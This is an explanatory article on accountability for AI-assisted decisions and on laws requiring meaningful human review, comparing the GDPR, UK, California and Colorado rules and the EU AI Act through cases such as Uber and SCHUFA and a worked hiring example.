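# Accountability for AI decisions and the requirement that a human has the final say

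## What accountability means and why humans are given the last word

Organisations use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, or to advise the people who decide. The laws and ethical codes that govern this use often require that someone answer for the system's output, and that a human have the final say when a decision seriously affects a person.

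A case about Uber, the ride-hailing company, involved both norms. Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app, and told them that the decision was final. The drivers sued, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out Uber's account of how it made such decisions. Software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. According to Uber, two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to weigh other facts as well.

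The court found this plausible for one driver, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account. It held the other three decisions to be solely automated, because Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced them and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. (In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a separate case that began with complaints from French drivers, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*; Uber has appealed.)

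The software picked out the driver, engineers wrote its rules, an employee in Kraków confirmed the result, and Uber ended the contract. Deciding which of them is accountable for the closed account requires a definition of accountability.

### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as little more than a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, separates this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. An outsider can check only for the mechanism. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a manager, a parliament, a court,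 an audit office or a professional body, and it need not be the actor's superior.

Any of these elements can be missing while the others are present. A bank that publishes a description of its credit model without addressing it to anyone in particular has no forum. An internal ethics board that receives reports but cannot question the people who wrote them is an audience rather than a forum. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in securing redress.

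The Uber case had all the elements of accountability. Uber had to explain itself, the court examined how Uber's staff had influenced the decisions, and it ruled against the company when the explanation was inadequate.

Accountability in this sense differs from three things that people often mean by the same word:

- **Causal responsibility** concerns what brought an outcome about. Uber's software helped to cause the closures, but software cannot justify its conduct or bear a consequence. Finding the cause is one step in calling someone to account. The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom the book chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, lists it beside judging the conduct and being able to sanction it.
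- **Legal liability** is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is one consequence that an actor may face. A company can also settle a claim without explaining anything, and then it has met a liability without giving an account.
- **Transparency** supplies a forum with information. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite that falls short of accountability, since publication does not oblige any particular body to examine what it receives.

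Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which is by nature retrospective, from control, which includes orders, rules and incentives that direct conduct in advance. Giving a human the final say is a form of control in this sense.

### Who does what, and where the human stands

Four parties appear in nearly every case. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system to make or inform its decisions. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The reviewer is the human the deployer assigns to check the system's output, with the power to override it, meaning to reject or change it. One organisation can be both developer and deployer.

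A human can oversee an AI system either in the loop, where no decision takes effect until the human has acted on it, or on the loop, where the system acts while the human watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. If a loan officer must approve each refusal letter before a lender sends it, the officer is a gate. If letters go out after an hour unless the officer objects, the officer is a switch. The two arrangements look alike on a busy day, but when the officer is off sick, refusals stop under the first and continue under the second.

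These terms describe a person's place in a process but not how well they do the job. By Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory signature puts a human in the loop even if signing has become routine. The law therefore needs two more terms. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who understands the output, weighs other information and has authority to change the result. A solely automated decision is made without such involvement, even if a human formally signs it. By Uber's account, a human was in the loop for all four drivers, but three of the decisions were still solely automated.

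Reviewers sign without checking for many reasons, including lack of time and automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

### From a French law of 1978 to UNESCO

The principle is much older than current AI. Article 2 of France's 1978 law on information technology, data files and civil liberties prohibited judges from basing an appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality, and it extended the rule to administrative decisions. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) treats this law as a forerunner of the modern right. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject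 to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated data processing meant to evaluate them.

The French rule prohibited courts from using an automated profile as any part of the basis for a decision, whereas the directive prohibited only decisions based "solely" on automated profiles. Whether a decision was allowed under the directive therefore depended on how much a human contributed to it, but the directive did not specify how much was enough.

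Neither law had much practical effect. Huq knew of only one German decision that touched on the 1995 right, and the court held that the right did not cover credit scoring. He also found little evidence of why legislators had wanted the right. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traced Article 15 to a worry that automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology, because it restates the preference for human decisions without giving a reason for it.

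The right gained force when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018. Article 22 restates the right, and the GDPR backs it with heavy fines. American courts have moved in the same direction more tentatively. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that courts could not use a risk score as the deciding factor when judging whether an offender could safely remain in the community.

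UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, extended the principle beyond data protection. It asks states to ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for AI systems to natural persons or existing legal entities. Humans may cede control to a system in limited contexts, though as a rule not over life-and-death decisions, and even then the system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

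### The arguments for a human decision

#### Errors the system cannot see

The most practical argument for giving humans the last word is that they can catch a system's mistakes. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into the result. A system uses only the variables its designers chose, and they may well have left out a fact that matters for only a handful of people. The system can't recover that fact through more computation, but a human can ask about it.

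Huq objects that an error rate can't be worked out from a single story. He argues that for tasks both humans and machines can perform, the machine will often make fewer errors overall. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, in which machine forecasts could have halved the rate of repeat offending among the people released, from 20% to 10%. He also points to Flint, Michigan, where the city dropped an effective tool for finding defective water pipes under community pressure and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Human reviewers also have faults. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists undue aversion to the system, excessive trust in it and the reviewers' own biases.

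Some arithmetic shows where the two sides actually disagree. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *w* of the outputs that were right. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If the system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, review reduces errors overall only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. The more accurate the system, the harder this condition is to meet. Taylor's helper could meet it because they found information the system did not have. A reviewer who looks at the same data for thirty seconds has no such advantage, and automation bias further lowers *c*, the share of errors caught. The argument from error therefore supports review by people who have additional information,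 but gives little support to review as such.

#### Dignity and the right to be heard

Even a correct decision may wrong the person it affects if nobody listened to them. On this view, people have a claim to take part in decisions about their own lives, and a system that reduces them to data points denies that claim. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) builds on this idea to propose an individual legal right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

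Huq is unimpressed by appeals to dignity. The word has too many meanings (one survey found five in US Supreme Court opinions alone), and the premise that humans treat people with more respect than machines do is an empirical claim that may be false. A welfare claimant might rather fill in a form on a screen than go before an official, a powerful stranger who may dislike her and judge her case in a hurry.

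That is a fair objection to arguments from dignity in general, but it is weaker against the right to be heard. Being heard means that someone can understand what the person says and change the result because of it, and even the disagreeable official can do that. The Amsterdam court looked for much the same thing when it asked whether Uber had spoken to the drivers. But a hearing can take place after a system has decided, so the argument supports an effective appeal to a human more directly than it supports a human in every decision.

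Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the argument that machines would decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Huq partly agrees. He accepts that machines should not take decisions with an ethical component, or decisions for which no sound measure of the outcome exists, such as the evaluation of employees whose performance nobody can measure well. They disagree about how many decisions are of this kind. Huq counts welfare determinations, hiring and bail among the plausible uses of machines, but anyone who thinks that judging a job applicant is already a moral matter will leave far fewer decisions to machines.

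#### Legitimacy

A public body exercises power when it refuses a benefit, and people expect an official to take responsibility for the reasons. Nevada's plan for appeals over unemployment benefits makes this expectation harder to meet. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews each recommendation and, if satisfied, signs it as the decision. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so it is easier to agree. The claimant may therefore receive reasons signed by a referee who did little of the reasoning.

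Another argument for human involvement is that it slows down the use of state power, which full automation would make easier to exercise. Huq takes this argument seriously, especially for armed drones, but doubts that an individual right to a human decision is the proper remedy. Individuals who may or may not complain are an unreliable check on a large organisation, so he would rather rely on frequent audits and other institutional limits. The Nevada plan gives his view some support, because five minutes of reading by a person would formally satisfy such a right there.

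### The responsibility gap

The last argument for giving a human the final say is about blame. People ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because that person controls it and can foresee its behaviour. But a system that learns acquires its behaviour from data and experience, so its maker and operator cannot in principle predict everything it will do. If responsibility requires control, no human will be responsible for some of the harms such systems cause. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. A reviewer with the final say seems to close the gap, because a person has once again chosen the outcome.

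Giving a human the final say may close the responsibility gap in name only. A reviewer who cannot understand the output, or has no time to check it, does not control the result in Matthias's sense either. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. The deployer can then blame the reviewer even if the reviewer was not at fault.

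An organisation can answer for a decision that no human took. Finding the guilty individual was difficult long before AI. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Courts and regulators often deal with this by holding the organisation itself to account for the collective outcome, without first working out which official did what. The same approach works for a learning system. The deployer may have been unable to foresee a particular error, but it could foresee that errors would occur, and it chose to use the system, how far to test it and when to switch it off. A court, regulator or other forum can ask it to justify each of those choices.

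A smaller gap remains, because organisations can pay fines and change their practices, but only people can be morally blamed or imprisoned. When individuals are punished, Bovens considers it morally far more adequate to judge each official by their own contribution than by rank or membership, but with a learning system that contribution may be slight or impossible to trace. He also noted in 2007 that most European countries exempted at least the organs of the state from criminal liability. A benefits agency or an army therefore often cannot be held criminally liable as an organisation.

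### Two separate norms

Several critics want to replace the right to a human decision. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his point as a claim to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity, and calls instead for legal mechanisms that foster human agency. All of these proposals still need accountability, and perhaps more of it, since someone would have to show a competent forum that the machine was well calibrated.

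Accountability and the human final say are separate norms, and either can exist without the other. Uber closed the accounts of three drivers without meaningful human involvement, but the company still had to answer for it. Conversely, an employer's recruiter might read every AI recommendation with care and reject half of them, while the employer keeps no records, gives no reasons and hears no complaints. The applicants would then get a human decision that nobody has to account for.

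Adding a human can even weaken accountability. Levitina points out that a deployer may read its duty to tell people about automated decisions as covering only solely automated ones. It can then add a human reviewer and claim that it has nothing to disclose, and people who do not know that a system assessed them are unlikely to challenge the result. Something similar happened in Amsterdam, where all four drivers had also demanded information about the automated decision-making. The court held that Uber had wrongly refused three of them. The request that failed came from the driver Uber had interviewed.

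## Deciding which decisions need a human

Legislators require a human only when a decision is serious enough for the affected person and a machine has in effect made it. Otherwise the requirement would also cover spam filters and film recommendations. A deployer has to check each kind of decision it takes, and the same decision can meet both conditions in one jurisdiction but not in another.

A law can define serious decisions by their effect or by listing fields. The GDPR and UK law cover any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whatever the field. California, Colorado and the EU's AI Act name particular fields, such as employment and lending. A list is easier to apply, but it leaves gaps. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam lost their income from the app, which is a significant effect however their contracts classified them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*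 covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it would probably exclude drivers who work as independent contractors.

The machine's role is harder to judge because most deployers put a person somewhere in the process. If a law applies only where no human took a meaningful part, deployers have an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Extending the law to every decision where the machine's output made more than a trivial difference also burdens deployers whose reviewers do the job properly.

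### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate characteristics such as a person's reliability, health or performance at work.

A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or legal status, as when a company cancels a contract or an agency refuses a statutory benefit. Under guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities decide whether other effects are similarly significant by considering whether the decision strongly affects someone's circumstances or choices, affects them for a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment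 without human intervention.

The Uber case showed that a decision can be "solely" automated even if a human confirms it. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts as fabricated if an employee routinely applies the output without influencing the result, and a real reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 reads like a right that people have to invoke, but the EU Court of Justice treats it as a general prohibition, which a deployer can breach even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

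- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the affected person and the deployer.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The affected person has explicitly consented.

A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under any of the exceptions, a deployer may base a decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in either case.

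The contract exception covers only "necessary" decisions, and a decision is not necessary if the deployer could reach the same goal by less intrusive means. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. Automated shortlisting may be necessary if the employer cannot in practice identify suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant applications by machine. The guidelines do not set a minimum number of applications for this argument to apply.

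### When a score is the decision: the SCHUFA judgment

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company. If that company only calculates the score and the lender decides whether to lend, both can deny having made a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in case C-634/21 (7 December 2023), which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

After SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment, a lender refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the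 EU Court of Justice.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR uses "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. Producing the score is profiling, and no human takes part in it.
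3. The score significantly affects the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a consumer who applies for a bank loan with too low a score is refused in almost all cases.
4. A narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it did not decide, and the lender could give none because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A credit score can still fall under Article 22 when a loan officer signs the refusal, depending on how much the officer's decision relies on it. The score is only one piece of evidence if the bank regularly lends to people with poor scores after looking at their income and savings, but it determines the outcome if the bank almost never lends to them.

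The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Whether SCHUFA's calculation is a prohibited decision depends on how strongly its customers draw on the score, which SCHUFA may not be able to observe. The ruling concerns credit scores passed to a third party. Its reasoning would apply equally to a testing company that scores job applicants for employers, although the Court did not have to decide that.

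*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In a separate bill of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would remove most of the limit on the contract exception. Readers relying on the present text may want to check whether that bill has become law.

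### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it in the UK's version with four new articles, in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

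Under Article 22B, a deployer that uses sensitive data for one of these decisions needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. The article also bars a deployer from taking a significant decision by machine alone if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that Parliament has approved in advance, such as preventing crime.

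Article 22C requires the deployer to tell people about any significant decision that is solely automated, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant, so the scope of the law can change without a new Act.

The UK now permits most automated decisions that it previously prohibited unless an exception applied. A lender in France must fit one of the three exceptions before it lets software refuse loans, whereas a lender in the UK can do so without one if it uses no sensitive data, has an ordinary legal ground and offers the safeguards. In the UK, meaningful human involvement therefore mostly determines what the deployer owes the affected person, and only sometimes whether the decision is lawful.

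The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out what it expects of reviewers in guidance on AI and data protection that predates the new articles. Reviewers should check the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it. Their role must be active and not just a token gesture, and they need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. A claims handler who sees only a red or green light may have the authority to reject a recommendation, but doesn't have the information needed to weigh it.

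### California's "substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) are part of its consumer privacy law and apply from 1 January 2027. They cover only businesses subject to that law, which are those that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

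The decision must be "significant", meaning it provides or denies something in one of five fields: financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. Employment includes work as an independent contractor, so California's list lacks the gap that Colorado's has for ride-hailing drivers.

The technology must also replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. It does so when the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The reviewer's part counts as human involvement only if the reviewer meets three requirements:

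1. They know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a reviewer fails any one of these requirements, the rules still apply to the decision. Suppose a property manager understands a tenant-screening score and may reject it, but never opens the application behind it. The manager has not met the second requirement, so the technology has substantially replaced the manager. If the manager does open the applications and weigh them, the rules do not cover the tool, even if the score made the difference in a close case.

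### Colorado's "materially influence"

A score only has to change the outcome of a decision for Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 to apply. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it has no revenue threshold and extends to nonprofits. Its list of fields is longer than California's, adding insurance, essential government services and public benefits. It also covers decisions about prices and other terms if they are likely to materially limit someone's access.

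The Colorado General Assembly defined "materially influence" to mean that the output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The output can affect the outcome by ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying people, or by constraining the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The Act also excludes many activities, including routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising, content moderation and certain kinds of fraud prevention. Software that only summarises or organises information for a human is exempt if it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A tool that condenses each CV to half a page would therefore normally be exempt, but the exemption would be in doubt if its developer added a line reading "strong match".

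Nobody can directly observe whether a score influenced a manager, so Colorado's Attorney General adopted a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules, which were adopted on 19 November 2026. Under Rule 6.2, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. The deployer then has to show that the output had no material influence, so an affected person does not have to show that the manager relied on it.

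The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision-maker worked. The evidence that Staney lists from the rules includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- the time reasonably necessary for that review;
- authority to conduct it, and expertise in the subject;
- decisions by the deployer that were not consistent with the output.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

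This evidence overlaps heavily with California's three requirements. Colorado, however, presumes that the law covers the tool unless the deployer proves otherwise, so a careful but undocumented review may not help the deployer. Staney points out that the presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. An employer that fails to rebut it owes applicants notices and a chance of human review, though a court order has paused enforcement for now.

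### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The laws described so far apply to decisions. The EU's AI Act applies to systems, and it classifies a system mainly by its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in traffic, water and electricity supply |
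| Education | Admission, marking, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, promotion, dismissal, monitoring |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, assessing the risk of offending |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
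| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

The list includes life insurance pricing and credit scoring, but not car insurance pricing or financial fraud detection. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as choosing targets.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, but the system's role in the decision matters for one exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. To qualify, it must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve completed human work, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A developer that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU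 database. The Omnibus simplified this duty but kept it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved this date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the new date in the amended Article 113. For AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley describes changes to dates, prohibitions, exemptions and supervision, but none to the eight areas of Annex III.

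Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but that date was already in Article 111(2) of the original Act, where it concerned systems on the market before the high-risk duties began. If it still covers only those systems, a benefits agency with an old eligibility system has until 2030, while an agency that buys a newly launched one in 2028 has no such grace period.

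### One hiring tool under every test

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job, and its software scores and ranks them. A manager interviews the top 20, with the scores on the screen, and hires one of them. The software rejects the other 480 applicants without anyone reading their applications. For legal purposes, the manager's choice among the 20 and the software's rejection of the 480 are separate sets of decisions. The employer would still describe the whole process as having a human in the loop, since a manager made the hire.

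| Law | The 480 nobody read | The 20 the manager interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Outside, if the manager's review is meaningful |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards; limits on sensitive data | Outside, on the same condition |
| California | Covered, if the employer is subject to the privacy law | Outside, if the manager meets all three requirements |
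| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered; the employer can rebut |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | The same high-risk system |

#### The 480

The manager decided to interview only 20 people, and the ranking alone determined which 20. The employer might argue that the manager's decision means a human rejected the rest, but nobody with the power to change the result considered anything about applicant 21 or applicant 300.

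In the EU these rejections count as solely automated, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment as a serious case, so the employer needs an exception. Consent is doubtful, because an applicant who must agree in order to be considered is not choosing freely. Necessity is also doubtful, because a person spending three minutes on each application could read 500 in 25 hours. Reading 20,000 would take 1,000 hours, and an employer could then plausibly say it had no practical alternative. Unless national law authorises the sift, this employer should have someone assess the 480 or use another method of selection.

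A British employer could keep the process, but it would have to give the 480 the safeguards of Article 22C. Article 22B would restrict the process if the software used, for example, health data from the application forms.

California's test is the hardest to meet, and the 480 meet it because the output determined who was denied an employment opportunity and no reviewer analysed it together with other information about the person. The state exempts some hiring tools from its opt-out and appeal duties if they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully, but its rules still cover the decision.

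The 480 also fall within Colorado's statutory definition, since the ranking was the only factor and it constrained the choice. The adopted presumption fits them less well. As Staney quotes it, it requires that the deployer reviewed the output, and if the software displayed only 20 names, the manager never saw the other scores. The August draft covered this case more clearly. It presumed influence whenever an output constrained a set of options or set a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). But the 480 hardly need a presumption, because no human made a judgement that could have led to their rejections instead.

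Skimming the remaining applications at thirty seconds each would take the manager four hours and put a human in the loop for all 500. Whether that involvement would be meaningful depends on what someone can learn from an application in thirty seconds, and on whether the manager ever moved anyone up the list.

#### The 20

The manager has met these 20 people and has information about them that the software lacks. If the interviews can change the order, the decisions to hire one and reject 19 are not solely automated under EU or UK law, and in California the tool has not substantially replaced the manager. If the manager always hires whoever the software ranked first, the interviews are a formality and all three conclusions reverse. Comparing past hires with the rankings would provide useful evidence, but it would not be conclusive, because a good manager will often choose the person a good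 ranking puts first.

In Colorado, the 19 rejected candidates are presumed to be covered because the manager saw their scores. The state's rules give nearly the same example, and the employer could probably rebut the presumption with interview notes and work samples. An employer could also try to avoid the presumption by giving the manager the 20 names in alphabetical order without scores. The manager wouldn't see the ranking, but would still know that the software had selected everyone on the list.

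An applicant's group makes no difference under the AI Act. The software filters applications and evaluates candidates, which are both listed uses. Because it profiles people, its developer can't claim that it only prepares for a human assessment. From 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will cover the software for all 500 applicants.

An employer can find such hidden decisions by listing every point where someone can drop out of a process and asking who looked at that person's case at each one. Here 96% of the applicants were already out of the process before the last step, which is the step the manager handles and the one that usually gets the attention.

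### How broad should the test be?

While Colorado was writing its rules, business groups and consumer groups wanted opposite things. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that the threshold in the statute itself was significantly lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that a general-purpose AI tool does not trigger the law if a human retains full authority over the decision, even if they refer to the tool's output.

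In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the October draft's presumption of influence. The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and it was "consistent with the outcome". The Chamber argued that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, so the Chamber said it would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have human review at all. The Chamber also argued that the presumption went beyond the statute, which requires that the output actually affect the outcome.

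The point about correlation is right. Suppose a tool and a reviewer each judge 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and neither influences the other. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82% without any influence. The adopted wording that Staney quotes applies when the deployer has reviewed the output, whether or not they agreed with it, and includes disagreement among the evidence for a rebuttal. This removes the faulty inference from agreement to influence, but it hardly meets the Chamber's wish for a narrower rule, since the rule now initially covers reviewers who reject the tool's advice as well.

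The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed joint comments in October 2026 with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would allow deployers to "continue to avoid responsibility". That concern applies to any threshold that depends on the reviewer's conduct, because the deployer assigns the reviewer, sets the time for each case and holds the records, and a rejected applicant sees none of this.

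The best argument for a presumption is that a deployer with a real review process can produce evidence of it at moderate cost, whereas an applicant would have to prove what a manager was thinking. The Chamber's objection still has some merit for small employers, whose managers may review candidates carefully without writing anything down. Under the presumption, they would have to document their reviews or send notices that they would not otherwise owe.

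The dispute is mostly about people like the 20. Even California's narrow test covers the 480 if the employer is large enough, but one of the Chamber's other requests could affect them. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set in advance by humans, such as threshold-based eligibility checks, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. A requirement that nurses hold a licence is clearly such a criterion. "Interview the top 20" is also a fixed rule that a human set in advance, but it does not determine who the top 20 are. If the exclusion also covered cut-offs on a machine's own score, an employer could reject 480 people without anyone reading their applications and treat the result as its manager's decision.

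## Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and reviewer

At least three parties contributed to the rejection of the 480 unread applicants. A developer built the ranking, an employer set the cut-off at 20, and a manager interviewed those who were left. The developer can say that it sold a tool and rejected nobody. The employer can say that it relied on a specialist supplier, and the manager can say that the other names never appeared on the screen.

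To sort out such a dispute, it helps to ask who knew of the fault or could have found out, who could have prevented the harm, and who can compensate the people affected. The answers depend on the fault, even when the same applicant loses the same job.

| What went wrong | Who could have known | Who could have prevented it | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks down career breaks, a pattern it learned from old hiring data | Developer, by testing; employer, by checking who drops out | Developer, for all customers; employer, by not using the tool | Developer, employer |
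| The employer ranks nurses with a tool built for office jobs | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| The manager sees that a finalist's CV failed to load and rejects her anyway | Manager | Manager; employer, if it allowed no time to fetch the CV | Employer |

The reviewer never appears in the last column because employers are normally liable to outsiders for what their staff do at work, and few reviewers could pay substantial damages anyway.

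The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose the hiring tool has 200 customers. The developer could find and correct the career-break problem once, for €100,000. If each employer had to spend €5,000 looking for it, the search would cost €1 million in total, and none of them could retrain the model afterwards. In the nurses' case, prevention would cost the employer less, because it would only have to read the instructions, while the developer would have to study 200 workplaces.

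### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The AI Act divides the work on high-risk systems roughly as follows. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must manage its risks, document it, put it through a conformity assessment before sale and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, look after the input data it controls, keep the logs and watch how the system performs. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

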